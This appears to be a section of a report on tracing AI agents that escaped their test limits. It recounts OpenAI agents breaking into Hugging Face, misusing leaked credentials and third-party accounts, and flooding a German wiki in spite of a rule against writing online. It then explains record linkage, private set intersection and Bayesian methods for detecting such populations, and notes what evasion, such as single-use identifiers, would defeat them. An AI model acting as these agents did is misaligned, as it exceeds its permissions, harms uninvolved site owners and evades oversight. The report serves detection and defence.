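Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and hired forensic specialists. It had also extracted indicators from the logs, but its public post listed no addresses, hostnames or account names, so it gave other companies nothing to search for in their own records. There are good reasons to withhold such details during an investigation. Publishing them can warn the attacker, and naming another company's machine can look like an accusation when that company may itself be a victim.

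### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. OpenAI had evidence in its systems of what its agents had done, but because it was asking as a possible victim, neither company had a reason to compare technical records.

The decisive alert came two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face and came from agents in another test attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, and their investigation led them to an earlier run that had used an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an uninvolved user whose login had leaked, and the agents had stored files there from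 July 9 to 13.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face again, this time so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It added that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

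The companies now had three shared identifiers, some of them stronger evidence than others. Several thieves can use the same leaked credential, so OpenAI took the first match to mean only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account's login had also leaked, so that match left the same doubt. The hostname was more specific because it pointed to one company's server. Coincidence could perhaps explain any one match, but it is unlikely to explain all three within the same few days. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection that day and made it public on July 21.

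The length of the assembly delay depends on which signal counts as the first. It was 55 days from the May 26 sighting, 23 days from the June 27 alert, and nine days from the start of the intrusion. June 27 is probably the fairest starting point, because that alert involved the same test and the same misuse of Artifactory, whereas the May episode arose in separate work. Any of these delays would have been more serious if the agents had been multiplying.

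The match came at most about a day and a half after the July 19 alert and took one exchange between the companies. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone knew which question to ask. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have had no reason to examine the storage account.

### What Modal, JFrog and Organization 1 could have known

On July 18, the day before that alert, at least five companies held some evidence of what the agents had done or of the flaws they had used. The explanations in the right-hand column are the ones that each company held or would most naturally have reached:

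| Company | Evidence in its hands | Natural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Old alerts, a message board and a compromised copy of Artifactory | Agents misbehaving in a hacking test |
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and a log of more than 17,000 events | An outside attacker using AI |
| Organization 1 | A user's account filling up with new files | The user's own uploads |
| Modal | A customer's application contacting many other services | Security research |
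| JFrog | A report of a serious flaw in its software | A routine bug report |

Modal rents out cloud computing power. One of its customers had put an application online for CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks, and anyone could use the application without logging in. From July 9, agents ran their own commands inside the customer's container, a closed-off space for running one program, and used the container to reach other services, including Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform.

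A provider like Modal can see how much data a container exchanges and with whom. On July 12, for example, an agent used the container to download a 731-megabyte private file. But an application built for hacking exercises is supposed to run strange code, and the download was small for a cloud provider. Because the application required no login, Modal had no account name to link to the agents. Its traffic records would have become useful once Hugging Face announced an intrusion over that weekend, provided someone asked Modal to check them.

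JFrog had less evidence. OpenAI ran the compromised copy of Artifactory on its own machines, so JFrog received no logs from it. On July 6, JFrog learned of the flaw OpenAI had found during the outage. Software companies regularly receive such reports from researchers who have harmed nobody, and a description of a flaw doesn't reveal that AI agents discovered it. A software maker can contribute useful evidence when several customers report the same new flaw at about the same time, since the same intruder may have attacked them all. In this case, OpenAI's copy is the only one the agents are known to have attacked.

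Organization 1 held the account that both OpenAI and Hugging Face later recognized. But the agents logged in with a valid credential, so to the service they would have looked like an existing user storing new files. Organization 1's name is not public, nor is anything about its monitoring.

No payment firm appears in this case because the agents used other people's logins and machines and never had to buy anything. Neither company mentions a CERT in its account of its response.

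### How much outsiders have checked

The independent review covers much of what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff knew at each point. Wijk and colleagues focused on July 7 to 13. OpenAI's terms excluded its own investigation process, the earlier incidents during training, and the later attack on its infrastructure. The reviewers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review.

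Critics thought these terms too narrow. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that the terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on the labs' goodwill for access. But the reviewers took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they noted gaps. They acknowledge weighing the risk of discouraging other labs from inviting investigators.

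The evidence for the timeline is therefore uneven. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports the dates of the intrusion, but it appeared four days before the link. The account of the warnings in May, June and July, and of the exchange on July 20, comes mainly from OpenAI, which had an interest in how that account sounded, although much of it is unflattering.

### DseWiki's spam problem

While some of OpenAI's agents were leaving notes in Artifactory, others were doing much the same on DseWiki, a public website. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts the wiki, which is about 25 years old. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

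The agents were working on timed research questions, such as finding a wage figure in US census data. The researchers who uncovered the case, quoted in Import AI (2026), said the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They got around that limit. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that this was worthwhile because the test mistakenly gave later groups of agents the same questions as earlier ones. An answer posted by one agent could therefore save another the search, which mattered because some deadlines were as short as 13 seconds.

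*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the timeline. Agents posted test links on a different wiki on May 11 and reached DseWiki on May 24. On June 2, a moderator noticed their posts and cleaned them up as spam. Edits jumped on June 16, totaled about 13,000 in the following week, and fell to zero on June 22. A last burst, on a different topic, followed on July 1 and 2.

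Treating the posts as spam was reasonable, because the agents began by posting long lists of links, as spammers do on open wikis. According to Cornelißen, the moderator spent weeks deleting pages by hand every evening. At the peak he removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The agents replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone restored it. In all, they created about 4,584 pages, compared with the 2,640 that DseWiki lists after 25 years.

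Some clues to their origin were easy to see. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name on an open wiki, so a moderator had little reason to believe it. About 98.5% of the edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily. Azure also has many other customers, and the wiki's staff could not look up which customer was using a given IP address.

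Microsoft could have looked it up but had no reason to, because even 13,000 edits in a week is trivial traffic for a large cloud. A complaint to Microsoft's abuse desk, with the addresses attached, might have reached OpenAI, which could then have compared the times of the edits with its agents' transcripts. But a volunteer dealing with what looks like ordinary spam is more likely to delete it than to report it.

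### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. The researchers noticed that visitors with links to OpenAI came to the wiki shortly before the activity stopped. According to Nolan, they concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, though the activity could also have stopped because a test ended on schedule. The stop on June 22 was also not final, since there were more posts on July 1 and 2.

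Reuters, which Willison quotes, cited anonymous sources in reporting on September 4 that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story appeared but did not say when it had learned of it, and it denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not give the date.

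If employees did discover the wiki in June, OpenAI had one more warning than its technical report on Hugging Face describes. That warning would have come within days of the June 27 scanning alert, and from a different project. Either discovery alone could have been dismissed as an oddity of one test, but together they would have suggested that agents in separate projects were setting up their own channels and using them to get around restrictions. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI was in a position to see both.

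### Reconciling the edit counts

Published figures for the agents' edits range from about 13,000 to 18,000. The main reason is that they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | The researchers' total for six wikis, May 11 to July 2 |
| Nearly 17,000 edits | The researchers' total for DseWiki |
| More than 15,000 edits | Reuters' figure for DseWiki |
| 14,666 edits | All the edits in the data that the researchers released |
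| 13,403 edits | The part of the released data that comes from DseWiki |

Cornelißen worked out most of this breakdown, and the figure of nearly 17,000 comes from ICTbusiness. The released data contain 81% of the researchers' total for all the wikis and 79% of their total for DseWiki. Reuters' "more than 15,000" is consistent with nearly 17,000. Outsiders can check the two smallest figures, so 13,403 is a firm minimum for DseWiki, and the true number is probably a few thousand higher.

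The reported duration varies for a similar reason. The activity on DseWiki lasted 39 days, from May 24 to July 2, which some accounts round to six weeks. If counted from the first test links on another wiki, the activity lasted 52 days, or nearly two months.

### How strangers found the agents

The researchers who uncovered the case had no access to OpenAI's systems. Sydney Von Arx belongs to the Nightingale Collective, a small research group. Cormac Slade Byrd and Spencer Kitts were contractors for the group, and Thomas Larsen was a co-author, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open internet.

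The researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from a different developer, what kinds of website such agents might have been able to post on. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and they used a script to check each kind. By late August they had found the posts on DseWiki. Nobody had identified them as the work of AI agents in the meantime, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The researchers published their report on September 4, 94 days after the moderator first cleaned up the posts. Leitner put the wiki behind a password the same day.

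The researchers could read the posts that agents had written under more than 3,700 names, but not the agents' instructions or reasoning. The team acknowledges gaps in its knowledge of what the agents did, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

Others soon extended the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the released data to his own AI agent. He told it to look for the odd names the agents had given themselves and the phrases they had reused. Within hours of the report's release, he was sharing sites that were not in it.

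Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By September 10 the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. The Nightingale researchers added 10 more sites to their own report. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

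Unusual names and phrases make good search terms. One agent on DseWiki called itself "GrocerySequenceAgentApr27", a name unlikely to appear on two websites by chance. After September 4, however, anyone could copy such a name as a joke. A page history showing that a post predates the report would rule that out, but it wouldn't show whose agent wrote the post. Most of the volunteers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and most had not been traced to any company, so they are better treated as leads than as confirmed incidents.

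A month later, on October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that Wikimedia discovered this, not OpenAI. Wikimedia, which was better equipped than DseWiki, named a likely source, whereas DseWiki's moderator had seen only spam.

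### Private records and public traces

The Hugging Face link depended on records that only two companies could read. Within a day of comparing the right items, they had a probable answer, including the name of the company responsible. The DseWiki researchers needed no permission, but their evidence went unnoticed in public for about two months after the last edits because nobody had thought to look for it. They also had to infer the source from account names, Azure addresses and a few visits to the site. OpenAI's confirmation removed the doubt about DseWiki, but the company had acknowledged none of the other sites when Axios reported on them.

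Outsiders can check the wiki findings more easily than the link between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Willison turned the wiki data into a searchable database within hours of its release, so any reader can examine the posts, while the logs that connected the two companies remain private. The search for public traces is also easier to repeat, because a volunteer can run the same names against another thousand websites. To repeat the private match, investigators would have to persuade each new company to open its records.

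Neither method would work as well on more careful agents. OpenAI's agents kept files for different attacks in the same storage account, and the wiki agents reused phrases from site to site. If each copy had used its own accounts and wording, the companies and the volunteers would have had much less to match.

Both investigations also led to a company that could answer questions. In the Hugging Face case, that company was OpenAI, which supplied most of the decisive evidence. It received the alert, found the storage account and recognized the credentials inside it. A rogue population would have no owner to do this. Hugging Face would still have had the name of the storage account, but it would next have contacted Organization 1 or Modal, neither of which had much reason to think anything was wrong.

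## Matching records that belong to the same agents

OpenAI and Hugging Face had only three shared identifiers to consider, so their staff could judge them by eye. Institutions comparing thousands of accounts need a method for deciding which records concern the same actor and how certain each match is. Statisticians call this record linkage or entity resolution, and they developed most of its methods to match records about people.

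*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the first computerized record matching to 1959, when Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The two files shared no ID number, so the team compared names, initials, birthplaces and ages, any of which could be wrong. They still found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were mistakes.

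### Scoring a pair of records

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this approach into a general theory. Their method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same actor. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when the records are a random pair from two different actors. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019) gives the resulting scores in bits:

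- A field that agrees adds log2(m/u).
- A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

Each positive bit of evidence doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same actor, and each negative bit halves them. A missing field leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose two cloud providers want to know which of their new accounts belong to the same customer, and they compare a secret credential, such as the key for logging in to a server. Let m, the probability that two accounts of the same customer share a key, be 0.9, because copies of an agent usually keep the key but sometimes replace it. Let u, the probability that accounts of different customers share a key, be one in a million. A shared key then adds log2(0.9/0.000001), or about 20 bits, of evidence for a match, while different keys subtract about 3 bits. For the type of GPU, let m be 0.8 and u be 0.2,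 since many customers rent the same popular chip. Agreement on the GPU adds only log2(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits.

Twenty bits may sound conclusive, but the providers are comparing a great many pairs. If each has 10,000 new accounts, there are 100 million possible pairs. If 100 actors have one account with each provider, then one pair in a million is a true match, and every pair starts with a score of about −20 bits. The table follows one pair through four comparisons, two of them with further invented values:

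| Evidence | Bits | Running total | Chance of a true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −19.93 | −19.93 | One in a million |
| Same secret credential | +19.78 | −0.15 | 47% |
| Same GPU type | +2.00 | 1.85 | 78% |
| Same unusual startup script (m 0.8, u 0.001) | +9.64 | 11.49 | 99.97% |
| Different billing country (m 0.6, u 0.1) | −1.17 | 10.32 | 99.92% |

Counting the pairs gives the same 47%. Of the 100 true pairs, 90 share a credential, as do about 100 of the nearly 100 million false pairs. So only 90 of the roughly 190 pairs that share a credential are real matches.

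Unrelated agents can hold the same credential if a thief sells it to both, or if both install ready-made software with a key left inside. If someone has posted the credential publicly, u might be closer to one in a thousand, and a match would add 10 bits instead of 20. Fellegi and Sunter also give more weight to agreement on a rare value than on a common one. Binette and Steorts mention a medical database in which 15,980 publications had an author called "J. Lee", so two records with that name may easily belong to different people.

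Adding the scores is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that a coincidence in one field doesn't make a coincidence in another more likely. The fields in cloud account records often aren't independent. Two strangers who follow the same online tutorial will rent the same GPU, install the same software and open the same network ports, and the scoring would count that one coincidence three times. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison in which correcting for this dependence improved the results when the fields were weak, but made little difference when they were strong. The correction therefore matters little for a match on a long private key, but is necessary for a match based only on GPU types and software versions.

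A provider can estimate u by counting how often randomly paired accounts agree. Estimating m requires pairs that staff know to be true matches, or an algorithm that alternates between guessing which pairs match and updating the probabilities. With either method, nearly all the true matches will be ordinary companies that use two clouds, so the estimate of m may not fit a rogue agent population, which may reuse its credentials more or less often than they do. Because ordinary companies also produce matches, a match shows only that the same actor is behind both accounts, not that the actor is an AI or that nobody is in charge of it.

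### When to link and when to ask a person

Fellegi and Sunter sort pairs of records into three groups. A pair that scores above the upper threshold is a link, a pair that scores below the lower threshold is a non-link, and a pair in between is a possible link that a person must check. Their rule keeps the middle group as small as possible for any chosen error rates, because checking by hand takes a lot of work.

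Some pairs stay uncertain even after a person has reviewed them. Binette and Steorts reproduce two entries from a list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, "Julian Andres Ramos Rojas" and "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date and place of death. They could be one man whose name text-recognition software misread from a photocopy, or a father and son. A cloud provider should set its thresholds by how much harm a false match or a missed match would do. A false match does little harm if the provider only asks another company to check an account, but it can do a lot if the provider suspends a customer.

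The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of records. The British Columbia files contained 3.9 billion possible pairs, and the computer could link only ten records a minute. Newcombe's team therefore compared only couples whose names sounded alike, a shortcut called blocking. Two clouds could likewise compare only accounts that share a credential, a card or an address. Blocking makes the work feasible, but it misses any true pair whose records differ on the blocking field.

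### Chains of accounts

Two records can have nothing in common and still belong to the same actor. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares a recovery email with account C, all three probably have one owner. In the dental practice example, the only link between the CERT's complaint and the bank's records is in the cloud provider's records, which contain both the server's address and the card that paid for it. *Scalable Entity Resolution Using Probabilistic Signatures on Parallel Databases* (2017) describes software that gives one label to all records connected by a series of matches.

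Each extra link in a chain of matched records adds a chance of error. If a chain has five links, each 95% certain, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is correct only about 77% of the time. A wrong link in a chain also does more damage than a wrong match between two isolated records, because it merges all the records on one side with all those on the other. According to *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), a single borderline match can join unrelated groups into "mega-clusters" when the matching software makes too many false links.

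Bitcoin investigators assume that addresses which pay together in one transaction have the same owner, since the payment needs a signature from each. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) reports results in which this rule alone linked about 69% of addresses. But CoinJoin combines payments from many users into one transaction, and *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (2020) explains that the rule then treats all of those strangers as one person.

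A second rule links payers to their change addresses. A Bitcoin payment often returns the unspent remainder to a new address that the payer owns, so identifying that address extends the chain. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) used a statistical model to find these addresses and accepted only predictions with a probability of at least 99%, which left 155.56 million. If 1% of those were wrong, about 1.5 million links would be false. Merging groups on every prediction produced one supercluster of 223.9 million addresses, which included 113 of the 273 groups with labeled owners.

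Clouds and AI labs would wrongly link unrelated customers if they matched records on details shared through a popular service. Suppose 5,000 customers of a virtual private network (VPN), which routes its users' traffic through shared servers, all reach an AI lab from one address. If the lab treated that address as a link, it would match about 12.5 million pairs of customers, nearly all of them falsely. Matching on a reseller's card or a public web proxy would cause similar errors. If a cloud provider then suspended the whole group, it would cut off thousands of honest customers to stop a few agents.

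The simplest remedy is to ignore identifiers that belong to known shared services or appear in too many accounts. Other remedies test the group itself. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes two methods. One admits a record only if it matches the record at the center of the group, and the other removes the weakest links until no two members are too dissimilar. *Entity Resolution in Practice* describes a check that takes up to three typical records from each of two groups, compares every pair across the groups, and blocks the merger if any pair fails. These checks can also split a real population whose accounts are connected only through long chains. They are most useful when the original matches are unreliable. On a small, clean set of restaurant records, the plain chain rule gave perfect results without them.

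### Comparing lists without handing them over

The methods so far only work if someone can read both sets of records, but a cloud provider won't want to give an AI lab its customer list, and the law may forbid it.

A common workaround is to hash the lists. A hash function turns an item such as an email address into a fixed string of characters, and the same item always produces the same string. Both companies could hash their lists and compare the strings. A hash is hard to reverse directly, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. IPv4, the older and still common internet format, has only about 4.3 billion IP addresses, so a computer can try them all. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, say this takes seconds for IP addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. In a 2022 case, the agency alleged that the counseling service BetterHelp had sent Facebook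 hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing and learn who was seeking therapy.

Hashing protects a long random API key much better than it protects the names, phone numbers and network addresses that make up most customer records, because nobody can try every possible key. Companies could therefore exchange hashes of stolen keys with little risk of exposing the keys.

Private set intersection avoids the guessing problem. It is a cryptographic method by which two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else about the lists. The classic version builds on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, an established way for two computers to agree on a secret. Suppose the cloud provider is the one that will learn the result:

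1. The two companies agree on a very large prime number and on a way to turn each item into a number below it. They do all the following arithmetic modulo the prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.
2. The cloud picks a secret number a, and the lab picks a secret number b.
3. The cloud raises each of its items to the power a and sends the results to the lab.
4. The lab raises them to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own items to the power b, shuffles them and sends them over.
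5. The cloud raises the lab's items to the power a. Every item on both lists now carries both powers, and the order of the powers makes no difference, so identical items produce identical results.

Suppose the prime is 23, the cloud's exponent a is 3 and the lab's exponent b is 5. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The cloud has one item, which becomes the number 4, and the lab has two, which become 4 and 9. The cloud cubes its 4 and sends the result, 18. The lab raises 18 to the fifth power and returns 3. The lab also raises its own numbers to the fifth power and sends the results, 12 and 8, which the cloud cubes to get 3 and 6. The cloud knows that the lab has its item because 3 matches the number the lab returned. It learns only that the lab has another item from the 6.

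With a prime this small, anyone could work out the secret powers, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. To check a guess about an item on the cloud's list, the lab would have to raise the guess to the power a, which it doesn't know. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) proposed the same procedure for phones during the COVID-19 pandemic, so that a person could check for contact with infected people without revealing where they had been.

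*DP-PSI* (2022) points out that classic private set intersection protects only the items the parties don't share. The companies also usually learn the length of each other's lists. A dishonest company could fill its list with guesses to test who the other's customers are, so the partners need limits on list size or a way to audit the entries. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. *Scalable private set intersection based on ot extension* describes private methods as several orders of magnitude slower than plain hashing, which companies used in practice despite its weakness. But the protocol in *Efficient Batched Oblivious PRF with Applications to Private Set Intersection* compared two lists of about a million items in 4.3 seconds, and took only 4.6 times as long as plain hashing on very large lists.

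Private set intersection works best for distinctive identifiers. If two clouds used it to compare GPU types, they would learn only that both rent out the same chips. A sensible approach is to use it first to find shared credentials, cards and addresses, and then have staff score the remaining fields for the few accounts that match.

### Calculating on data that nobody shares

Sometimes institutions want a total or a pattern instead of a list of matches. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing what each put in. Suppose three payment firms want to know how much a group of linked accounts has spent on servers. Each firm splits its amount into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and gives one to each of the others:

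| | Piece for firm A | Piece for firm B | Piece for firm C | True amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 4,000 | −3,500 | 700 | $1,200 |
| Firm B | −800 | 2,100 | 1,700 | $3,000 |
| Firm C | 1,000 | −1,900 | 1,800 | $900 |
| Sum | 4,200 | −3,300 | 4,200 | $5,100 |

Each firm announces only the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to $5,100, and no firm has seen another's amount. Similar techniques can handle more complicated calculations, though they need more computing and communication.

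In federated learning, institutions train a shared model without pooling their records. Each one trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them and sends back an improved model. The shared model can help every bank recognize a pattern that only one of them has seen, but it doesn't show which accounts at different banks belong to the same actor.

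### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested several of these ideas on money laundering. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) used synthetic data, meaning invented transactions that imitate the statistics of real ones. The data covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies, with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. Researchers hid two kinds of laundering in it. In one, money passed through layers of accounts at different banks, and each layer kept a small cut. In the other, launderers split the money into amounts too small to trigger a report.

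The researchers first measured how many launderers the usual fixed rules would catch if each institution used only its own data. They then tested four ways for institutions to collaborate using machine learning. Any transaction data that left an institution had encrypted account identifiers and random noise added to the payments.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
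| Fixed rules, no cooperation | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| One central system per country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One central system for all six countries | About 75% | 80% |
| National systems, with federated learning between countries | 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning only | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

Cooperation doesn't explain all of these gains. Models that used only one institution's data already reduced false positives by about 40%, as much as the arrangement that relied on federated learning alone. The best model found about 80% of the launderers with unprotected data from all six countries, and slightly fewer, 75%, when the data were protected.

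Federated learning alone found almost as many launderers as the other arrangements, but it could miss the links between them. Only the system covering all six countries could reveal a network that crossed borders. An investigator looking for a rogue AI population would need those links, since a hundred suspicious accounts could belong to unrelated thieves.

The test was also easier than real life. Every institution used the same format, no fields were missing, and the laundering patterns stayed the same over time. The models learned from correctly labeled examples, but nobody has labeled examples of a rogue agent population. BIS had hoped to do all the calculations on encrypted data, but this proved infeasible at the test's scale. It did not test private set intersection or secure multi-party computation. It also warned that someone might reconstruct private records from the model updates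 in federated learning.

BIS's *Project Aurora* web page, last updated in July 2025, calls real-world trials essential and invites case studies for a second phase, but gives no results from that phase. The payment network Swift and 13 banks ran trials with more than 10 million test transactions, according to AMLP Forum's *Swift with 13 global banks develop AI driven privacy focused tools*. In one trial, banks could check information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. *Privacy-Preserving Identity Management and Software Bill of Materials Vulnerability Detection* (Georgieva Belorgey, Cogliati and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that applies privacy-preserving tools to information about cyber threats, which is closer to what clouds and CERTs would exchange.

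### What defeats matching

Incompatible formats can hide a match even when both institutions hold the same identifier. If one firm writes a phone number with its country code and another leaves it out, private set intersection will treat the two entries as unrelated. Companies can fix this, but they have to agree on a format for every field before comparing records. According to *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) from GCFFC, a coalition of banks, authorities and other groups, even the government units that receive reports of suspicious transactions can't match them across borders.

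Inaccurate timestamps cause a similar problem. Suppose a cloud starts 1,000 servers an hour, and investigators want to know which one a particular payment was for. If both records are accurate to the minute, about 17 servers fit. If one of the timestamps could be off by an hour in either direction, about 2,000 fit, and the investigators lose nearly 7 bits of evidence. Time zones and delays in processing payments can easily cause errors that large.

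The institutions often have no identifier in common. An AI lab has an API key and a network address, while a bank has a name and an account number. Payment processors commonly replace a card number with a code that differs from one merchant to the next, so two companies that charge the same card may have nothing to compare. A third institution can sometimes link the records, if investigators know which one to ask. The processor knows which codes stand for the same card, and a cloud provider may know both a customer's card and the address of the customer's server.

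Single-use identifiers are the hardest obstacle to matching. If each copy had its own key, card and email address, m (the probability that two records from the same actor agree on a field) would be close to zero for all three. At an m of 0.01, finding different keys on two accounts lowers their match score by only about 0.01 bits, which is almost no evidence about whether the accounts are linked.

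Using everything only once takes discipline, though. Bitcoin users can create a new address for every payment for free, yet *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* lists address reuse as one of the main reasons investigators can group addresses. An agent that opens a new bank account also faces another identity check. Even if a population kept its accounts separate, they could still show similarities in timing, wording and server setup, although each similarity would give only a few bits of identifying information.

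## Weighing weak signals together

To judge whether a rogue population is behind a set of matched records, investigators have to weigh the signals against the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if there is a rogue population, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. When signals are independent, their ratios multiply.

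In a variant of the dental practice example, the odds that a rogue population runs the account start at 1 to 10,000. The ratios in the table are invented.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Probability if all four are independent | Probability if the second only repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| CERT: a dental practice reports that stolen files went to the account's server | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
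| Cloud: the abuse desk has a complaint about the same server | 15 | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Payment firm: dozens of small payments, nearly all spent on servers | 8 | 19% | 1.6% |
| AI lab: requests at all hours | 5 | 55% | 7.4% |

The four ratios multiply to 12,000, so the odds become 12,000 to 10,000, or about 55%. The strongest signal alone gives only 0.2%.

The answer depends just as much on the base rate. With the same four signals, starting odds of 1 to 1,000 give a probability of 92%, while odds of 1 to 100,000 give 11%. Nobody knows which odds are closer to the truth.

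An uncertain match between records also weakens the evidence. If the payment record has a 20% chance of belonging to an unrelated customer, its ratio falls from 8 to 6.6 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1), and the final probability falls from 55% to 50%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The last column of the table is for the case where the CERT forwarded the dental practice's report to the cloud, whose abuse desk logged it as a complaint. The complaint then adds no new evidence, so its ratio is 1 and the final probability is about 7%. An analyst who saw two entries from two institutions, with different dates and wording, could easily count the same report twice. To avoid this, each institution has to record where its information came from and pass that on with the signal.

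Signals can also partly overlap. Suppose 75% of rogue accounts and 5% of non-rogue accounts draw an abuse complaint, which gives the ratio of 15. But among non-rogue accounts with a CERT report against them, perhaps half draw a separate complaint, because one break-in often upsets several people. If the figure for rogue accounts stays at 75%, the complaint's ratio is only 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, once the CERT report is known, and the final probability is 11%.

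A more serious problem is that human thieves may produce all four signals too. Suppose thieves run 50 accounts for every rogue one, and their accounts show the full set of signals just as often. Even if no honest customer shows the full set, the odds that an account showing it is rogue are only 1 to 50, or about 2%. Adding a fifth or sixth signal that thieves also produce would not help. Investigators would need evidence that separates an unattended agent from a criminal, such as an account holder who never answers messages that require a person.

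### Where the likelihood ratios come from

A cloud provider can measure the denominator of a likelihood ratio by counting how often ordinary accounts draw complaints. Measuring the numerator, the complaint rate for accounts run by rogue AIs, would require a confirmed rogue population. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on DseWiki are only a rough guide to that rate, because they never had to support themselves.

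Animal health researchers have faced a similar gap in their data. Andersson, Faverjon and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance*, applied the odds formula to weekly reports of sick horses in France. They had several years of ordinary reports but none that covered a West Nile outbreak, so they added artificial outbreaks modeled on past ones. Where no such data exist, they suggest relying on expert knowledge or assumptions.

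Those assumptions can reverse the meaning of the evidence. In one of their examples, a region that normally reports about five cases a week now reports ten. If an outbreak would add about ten cases, the ten reports are evidence for one. If it would add about thirty, they are evidence against one, because there should have been many more. Similarly, a small rise in odd GPU rentals could be evidence for a rogue population that grows slowly and uses little compute, and against a fast-growing one.

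The absence of a signal also needs a ratio, usually below 1, which depends on timing. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence*, a follow-up that used records of cattle deaths, considers a disease in which one syndrome usually appears before another. A peak in the later syndrome alone counts against an outbreak. When only the earlier syndrome has peaked, the missing peak doesn't count against an outbreak, because it may still be coming. If an AI population rents servers for weeks before it breaks into anything, an early lack of CERT reports is only weak evidence against its existence.

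Small errors in the ratios multiply when the ratios are combined. The true probability is 7%, not 55%, if each of the four invented ratios is twice as high as it should be, and 95% if each is half as high as it should be. The 55% figure is therefore more precise than anyone can justify, but the calculation still shows which assumption matters most.

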